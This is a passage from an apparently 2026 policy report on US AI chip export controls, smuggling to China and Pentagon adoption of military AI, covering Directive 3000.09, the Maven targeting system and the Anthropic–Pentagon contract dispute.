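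More money does not help much if the bureau is badly run. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials describe "chaos" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. These officials have grievances, but other evidence also suggests trouble. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck. A bipartisan Senate bill would reform licensing and set up technical advisory committees (Bennet, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, 2026). And when BIS announced its most important chip rule in years, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

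BIS has been punishing export control violators more heavily while the government offers companies fewer training sessions, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, worries that compliance is becoming harder to manage. German app developers had similar difficulty complying with Europe's privacy law.

### How chip controls are meant to work

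The controls restrict sales to China of finished AI chips and of the machines, software and components that Chinese factories would need to make their own. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China.

The October 2022 rule restricted finished chips that could both calculate very fast and exchange data very fast with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year.

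BIS closed this gap with a rule published in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new test relied mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but has a large, fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

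### Four years of changing rules

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights (trained parameters) of some closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

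The US government changed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 2025. In April it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion loss. In July it decided to allow sales again, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same day, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government got a 25 percent cut.

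The H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked eight months earlier. The formal rule followed in January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026) and ended the presumption that officials should refuse a licence. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States, which still allows a very large number of sales for a chip as widely sold as the H200.

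The government also suspended a rule after China retaliated. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which could otherwise have bought through these subsidiaries. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Each side suspended its new measures under a trade truce, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) put off the American rule until 9 November 2026.

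Other gaps stayed open much longer. A company in China could not legally buy the best chips, but it could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. BIS's controls did not cover this because they apply to the movement of goods and technology, and renting a computer moves neither. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 officials began to map how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the success of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

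The present rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It controls exports of the chips rather than the rental itself, requiring a licence if the seller knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which helps companies such as online retailers. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, though mostly not for sales to American companies operating there. And it finally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

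A "significant" amount is a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s, across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm notes that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so lawsuits may follow.

### How much computing power China gets anyway

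Chinese factories are far from able to close the seven- to tenfold American lead in computing capacity. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China lacks extreme ultraviolet machines and doesn't have enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

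Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave a larger estimate of the American lead in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were produced in roughly a hundred times the quantity. Multiplied together, these figures make American output of computing power about 400 times China's, whereas the 4 percent figure makes Nvidia's only 25 times Huawei's. The lower ratio looks closer to the truth, since Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a year in which Nvidia sold several million.

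Even a production gap of 25 to one is much wider than the gap in installed capacity. The two ratios do not cover exactly the same companies, but the difference suggests that China still relies heavily on American-designed chips. It bought many of them legally, either before export rules covered them or under a licence, and smugglers brought in others.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newer article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. A data centre uses very roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, depending on the model, so 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1.1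 million chips. That is several times the number Huawei produced in 2025, and most of them are better than Huawei's.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average about $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is the price of a server full of AI chips.

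Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. The rest of their total depends on private sources that outsiders cannot check, and SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data. Nanos and colleagues think the largest flow of smuggled chips comes from the United States. Companies have started to treat the problem as serious. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related data centres.

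Smuggling can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate sale. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the data-centre company Megaspeed made deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and reports suggest that some may have gone to China. To find out whether any did, an official would have to know who owned the company, who its customers were and where the chips were after delivery.

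### DeepSeek's account of its constraints

DeepSeek's papers give the clearest view of how the controls affected a Chinese developer. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. In its technical report of December 2024, the company put the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips.

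The engineers spent much of their effort working around the H800's slow links. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and scheduled the work so data moved while the rest of the chip was calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The model they designed uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

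These methods made up for only some of DeepSeek's shortage of computing power. In a December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. Many people concluded from DeepSeek's methods that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient, but an American company can use the same methods on many more chips.

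The present threshold for rented chips would still let a Chinese company train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without its data centre needing a licence. DeepSeek's figures imply that training V3 on 760 chips would have taken about five months, instead of two months on 2,048. But V3 took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a run of 10²⁶ operations on the same 760 chips would take more than twelve years. The rule can therefore prevent a Chinese company from renting a large training cluster if officials enforce it, but it leaves plenty of room for smaller experiments.

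### Did the controls strengthen China's open models?

Controls could also backfire if Chinese developers, cut off from the best chips and unsure of their access to American models, build alternatives that are harder to contain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It counts forks, the copies that developers make of a project to use or change it.

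Around major American policy events, language model projects associated with China each gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted relatively more of their work towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

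Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations, and there are other explanations for them. Interest in language models was growing quickly in China throughout the period, and policy events can fall close to other news. The Diffusion Rule appeared five days before DeepSeek released R1. China had also promoted open-source software in its five-year plan of 2021, before the main chip controls. The study makes it more plausible that the controls encouraged open models, but it cannot show how much of the growth would have happened without them. It also does not measure whether China's best models came closer to the American frontier as a result.

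### Should the controls be tighter?

Anthropic argues that the controls have worked and that China remains close because of loopholes. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened the controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has left the loopholes open, and China has caught up or moved ahead with the help of American chips. Chhabra told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control in the competition, and urged them to oppose sales of the H200.

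Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. Chinese companies sell cheaper models that compete with its own, and every chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China is one that an American company might buy. But some of Anthropic's evidence comes from people with the opposite interest. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". The executive wants to buy the chips and so has a reason to stress how useful they are, but the company would have no reason to lobby for them if they made no difference.

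The paper's numbers do not fully support a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which tighter controls leave the United States with about 11 times China's computing power. Current estimates of that ratio are not far below 11, yet the lead is only about six months. Tighter controls could still matter a great deal if the ratio would otherwise fall, for example because Nvidia sold large numbers of H200s to China. But most of the increase in the lead from six months to 12 or more would have to come from stopping leaks of knowledge, which chip controls do not do.

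Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises technology companies on China, thinks the export controls as a whole do more harm than good. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Triolo estimates that they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they would have spent on research. China has retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Triolo also thinks the controls block cooperation on safety and could make a war over Taiwan more likely if Chinese leaders came to believe that chips made there were about to give the United States a decisive advantage.

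The retaliation has proved as serious as Triolo feared, because it led Washington to suspend one of its own rules. The industry's losses are harder to judge. Nvidia lost billions on the H20, but for much of this period it could sell every advanced chip it made, so it often replaced lost Chinese sales with sales to other customers. Makers of chipmaking machines had fewer other customers.

Triolo also argues that the military justification is weak, because the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies and no army would put sensitive data in a foreign data centre. But a civilian company can train a general model on rented chips in Malaysia, and the army can then run a copy at home without sending its data abroad. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

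### What are chips worth if algorithms drive progress?

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI ability had historically come from using more computing power. Kaplan stated in December, however, that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to design and train models, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Both can be true if the balance has shifted. If better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability every year, a country that is short of chips can reach it sooner.

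Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and better algorithms divide the computing power needed for any given ability by *a* each year. The leader builds a model using everything it has. The follower can match that model once the power needed has fallen by a factor of *R*, which takes

*t* = ln *R* / ln *a* years.

If the follower's computing power also grows by a factor of *b* each year, *a* becomes *a* × *b*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated *a* at about six. The table gives the delay in months for three values of *R*: one estimate of the gap between leading companies (3.5), the lowest estimate of the gap between the countries (7), and the figure Anthropic cites for tighter controls (11).

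| Leader's advantage in computing power | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year | Sixfold, and the follower's computing power doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 times | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| 11 times | 26 | 16 | 12 |

The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the lead that a given advantage in chips provides. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns, since each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, about four and a half in the middle column. The six months in the top right cell match the actual American lead, but this may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that the follower learns every new algorithm as soon as the leader does.

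That assumption matters most for policy. Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. If those algorithms stay secret, a country with fewer chips discovers fewer of them and falls further behind than the table suggests. If they leak, that country benefits from experiments it lacked the chips to run. Chip controls and protection against theft therefore depend on each other more than they did when progress came mainly from larger training runs. Slowing leaks was also the more effective measure in Gan's race model.

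The effect of the controls also depends on which chips they cover. A limit on large clusters does little to prevent research that consists of many small experiments. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could rent several hundred chips in each of ten data centres without any of the centres needing a licence, as long as they are not linked and have few other Chinese customers. The company could test many ideas this way, though it could not train one very large model.

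### Bad rules or weak enforcement?

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power in at least seven ways, and most of them were legal.

| Route | Was it legal? |
|---|---|
| Buying H800s | Yes, until October 2023 |
| Buying H20s | Yes, except for a few months in 2025 |
| Buying H200s | Yes, with a licence, under the January 2026 rule |
| Renting chips abroad | Generally yes, until November 2026 |
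| Using data centres in the United States from China | Yes |
| Buying chips through a subsidiary abroad | Not without a licence, since November 2023 |
| Smuggling | No |

Better enforcement would have stopped only the last two. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell. In the first years of the controls, the design of the rules limited their effect more than weak enforcement did. BIS took a year to deal with the H800 and four years to deal with rentals. The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because no chip leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build such data centres themselves and use them from abroad.

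Enforcement has become more important since then. If the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is anywhere near right, smuggling alone has given China more computing power than Huawei's factories did in 2025. The ban on buying through subsidiaries was also poorly understood or widely ignored. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance reminding exporters of a requirement that was already two and a half years old (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

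The president chose to allow the sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, partly for revenue and partly for the sake of a trade deal. Officials knew how powerful the chips were and had the legal authority to block the sales, so more inspectors or better-drafted rules would not have prevented them.

The controls have probably still protected part of the American lead. Chinese developers say they are short of chips, and Chinese factories cannot supply enough. But Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals, so they might have remained somewhat behind even without the controls. How much more protection the controls can add depends largely on BIS. To enforce the November rule, the bureau must find out who ultimately owns the customers of data centres in dozens of countries, and whether facilities that look separate are linked. The first deadline for those data centres is in mid-February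 2027.

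## Do tested and trusted systems spread faster, in armies and in export markets?

Export controls can keep a rival short of computing power, but they do not get a country's own soldiers, companies or allies to use the AI it already has. If wide use matters more than early invention, as Ding argues, governance could also bring power by encouraging adoption. Rules and testing would make AI systems more reliable, so people would adopt them sooner and trust them with more important work.

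Each step can fail. Testing takes time, so it helps only if it shortens adoption by more than it delays release. Suppose an army would need 24 months to bring a new system into general use because officers distrust it, but only 15 if independent testers had vouched for it. A three-month test would then bring general use forward by six months, while a twelve-month test would set it back by three. Buyers must also be able to tell a well-tested system from a poor one and care about the difference, and they may not care much if other people are the ones harmed when the system fails.

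The market for airliners comes close to meeting these conditions. Airlines cannot judge the safety of a new aircraft themselves, and a crash could ruin them. For decades most foreign regulators largely accepted the judgement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which helped Boeing sell the same aircraft worldwide. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. European regulators insisted on their own review, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a few regulators decide which airliners may fly and nobody has that power over AI models.

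### Money, organisation and adoption

Armed forces also have good reason to care whether a system works. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that, to benefit from a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. An expensive innovation that fits existing habits favours powers that are already rich, while a cheap but disruptive one gives newcomers a chance, because established forces have more careers and traditions to protect.

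Horowitz tests the theory on battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. Britain built the first carriers, but its admirals saw them mainly as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to fight with carriers at the centre. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some older groups with settled methods never took it up. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, object that Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide. The objection is serious because a theory can fit almost any history if researchers choose how to measure flexibility after seeing who adopted what.

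AI looks cheap for armies to buy but hard to absorb. An army can license a frontier model for a tiny fraction of the price of an aircraft carrier, but officers won't get much out of it unless they change how they plan and whom they trust. Testing can help if officers hold back because they doubt the system, but not if they hold back because it threatens their budget or their job.

The Pentagon's biggest adoption project of 2026 is a reorganisation. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the services were due to get instructions on creating careers in robotics by 4 December, the president should have a nominee for commander by 7 January,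 and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Even this hurried reorganisation takes a year, about twice the American lead of six months in frontier models. An army that reorganised faster could get more out of a six-month-old model than its rival gets out of the newest one.

### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that the directive does not ban these weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can mean deciding when and where to send the weapon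 rather than approving each shot.

The text of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out a review in several steps:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Testers try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
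3. Before the weapon goes to the troops, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
4. If engineers later change its algorithms, targets or surroundings substantially, it needs a new review.

Many systems are exempt from the senior review. These include weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen, and supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyberweapons, or to software that is not itself a weapon.

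It is hard to show that this review has delayed any weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Either way, the review delayed no weapon in roughly its first six years, unless it discouraged engineers from proposing one.

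Outsiders know less about what has happened since. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Congress now requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons and notice of every waiver. Official statements can also confuse matters. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement, and its senior review exists for weapons that can attack without an operator's approval.

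### The case for speed

Opponents of lengthy reviews argue that a weapon can be out of date by the time officials approve it. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jamming methods within weeks. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do, though it favors improving weapons reviews, not abolishing them. The Pentagon's approvals for weapons that shoot down drones have historically been lengthy, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

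Unreliable weapons can also be very effective. In a 2025 study of the war in Ukraine for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Yet drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can fail most of the time and still be worth buying. Ukrainian soldiers find out which drones work by using them.

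In January 2026 Hegseth made speed official policy. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Defense Department, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI might not do quite what its users intend. Under the strategy, troops should get the newest models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. In May 2025 Hegseth had already cut about half the staff of the office that oversees realistic weapons tests.

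President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders standard methods for testing them. The administration evidently thinks the armed forces can adopt AI quickly and keep it reliable if officials remove only the barriers that serve no purpose. That depends on whether testers can keep up with a new model every few months.

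The best policy probably differs between weapons. Little is lost when a cheap drone misses, but an air defence battery that fires at the wrong aircraft can kill friendly aircrew. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. After the first shooting, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, which gave up some of the speed that automation was supposed to provide. Distrust limited how crews used the Patriot for a while, but two decades later it is still one of the most sought-after air defence systems in the world because few other weapons can stop a ballistic missile.

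### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, but no earlier staff could have prepared so many targets so quickly.

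One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

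It is unclear which AI models played a part in the Minab strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and court filings in June showed that it also used a government version of xAI's Grok during the war. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

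The three explanations in the press call for different remedies. If the target file was out of date, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake, and no test of the model would have found it. If the system proposed the school as a target and officers approved it too readily, testers would have to study how people behave when a machine gives them hundreds of targets a day. If someone raised a warning and nobody acted on it, the command was at fault. Only the second explanation supports more testing of AI, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it is correct.

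Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped. Its senior review covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves, whereas Maven recommends targets to people, who launch ordinary missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it would require the review for far more software.

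The deaths in Minab did not noticeably slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The June memorandum and the new drone command both came afterwards. Resistance came from Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The phrase is already in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. If it became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

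Senator Ruben Gallego made the military argument for caution in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country if an autonomous weapon killed that country's soldiers or civilians. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Unreliable AI could plausibly reduce American power in this way, since the United States fights most of its wars from other countries' territory. No ally is known to have closed a base for this reason.

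### Two meanings of reliable

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how differently a supplier and an army can understand reliability. Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute grew after reports that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth's strategy required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

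Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds. He argued that today's models were not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without a person, so the limit on such weapons would protect American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon replied that it obeyed the law and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do. It also had a reliability argument, that an army cannot depend on a system if the supplier may object to how the army fights. The June memorandum turned this argument into policy by requiring that no company be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval.

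On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers linked to foreign enemies. A federal judge blocked the label a month later. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, with Claude reportedly still running in Maven. The armed forces relied on the model too heavily to replace it immediately.

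Both sides had a point, and the outcome served neither well. Anthropic lost its contract, and the Pentagon fell out with a leading AI developer just before a war. A clear law on autonomous weapons and surveillance could have settled in advance the questions the contract left open. Such a law would have to define autonomy. The directive's definitions came up in the February dispute, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that they need an update.

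### What Chinese officers worry about

Chinese military writers have many of the same doubts. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The Chinese experts were not sure AI was trustworthy enough for combat, and they complained about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have little combat data of their own. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of such data among America's main advantages.

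Control matters to Chinese officers for political reasons too. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, which has always insisted on commanding it. Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into that principle. Commentators in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argue that people should make the plans and machines should carry them out. But the wish for control can also favour automation. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania pointed out that Chinese commanders might use AI to make up for inexperienced officers and soldiers.

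These articles suggest that Chinese forces will not simply hand decisions to machines while American officials are still reviewing theirs, but they are not orders, and openly published work may not reflect what the army is building. China's diplomacy is less reassuring. China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2018, but it defined them so narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. It also has not joined the 58 states that endorsed an American declaration on responsible military AI.

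The two governments have publicly agreed on one point, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their two-sentence statement is not binding and provides for no inspections. It also leaves open how far AI may shape what leaders see before they decide, for instance by analysing warnings of an attack. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so the promise was easy to make, and there is reason to expect both sides to keep it because neither would gain by cheating.

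### The Brussels effect

A government can influence what people buy in export markets by writing the rules for those products. In 2012, the law professor Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for what happens when companies follow European rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already obey them.

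Bradford lists five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to leave, and the regulator must have the skill and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than elsewhere, because a product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold everywhere. They must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, it must be impractical for companies to make different versions for different markets.

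Europe's privacy law met these conditions well enough that Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide in 2018. AI meets the last condition less well. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024 while releasing them elsewhere, and developers file their chatbots with regulators in China without changing what they sell abroad. A rule about how a company trains its models would spread more easily, because few companies would train a frontier model twice. The European Union has also become less sure of its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

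The Brussels effect gives Europe influence over other countries' products, but it has not made European companies the main sellers of those products. Most of the companies that adapted to Europe's privacy law were American. A government that hopes to gain from strict rules therefore needs companies that can sell products that meet them. The United States and China have such companies, but neither country is trying to win customers by having the strictest rules.

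### Two programmes for the rest of the world

Within a few days of each other in July 2025, the United States and China published plans for spreading AI abroad. Trump signed an order to promote the export of complete American AI systems. China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

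| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications | Open-source models, infrastructure, training and a say in the rules |
| Who delivers it | Groups of American companies with government financing and diplomatic support | Chinese companies, the United Nations and the proposed organisation in Shanghai |
| What it asks | That partners build on American technology | Support for China's role in setting rules |
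| Main weakness | Washington can cut off supplies | China has few advanced chips to spare |

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* notes that the American plan repeatedly describes AI as a race, while the Chinese plan emphasizes cooperation but contains fewer specifics. Both governments want other countries to depend on them. Geopolitical Monitor argues that China uses technical standards bodies to make its products hard to replace, and that it could win politically by writing the rules even if American companies sell more. This seems doubtful for AI, because most international AI rules are voluntary and buyers can ignore them.

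The American effort to promote AI exports also conflicts with American export restrictions. A government that wants to build its public services on Nvidia chips has watched Washington change its export rules repeatedly. Each change may have had good reasons, but together they make the supply look unreliable in the same sense that the Pentagon found Anthropic unreliable. China cannot offer nearly as many chips, but anyone can copy its open-weight models for almost nothing, and no government can take them back.

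In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) doubts that the United States and China want very different things from AI governance, a difference that might force other countries to choose between them. Turbov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies' priorities converged on goals such as accountability, data protection and help for workers, though their methods differed. The researchers had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines.

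Turbov's main example is transparency, which international bodies approach differently. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, wants officials to authorise AI decisions, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 group of large economies relies on shared principles. Turbov thinks countries should accept each other's methods when those methods protect people equally well, so that companies don't have to follow different rules in every market.

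The finding is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. The bodies are not independent, since many countries belong to several of them and the G20 took its principles from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Diplomats also tend to agree on goals that nobody could oppose. The study covers international bodies, so it cannot show whether the United States and China want the same things. It does suggest that a country will not attract many customers just by saying its AI is accountable, because everyone says that. Test results that foreign officials accept would help more, as the FAA's approval helped Boeing.

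### What buyers choose

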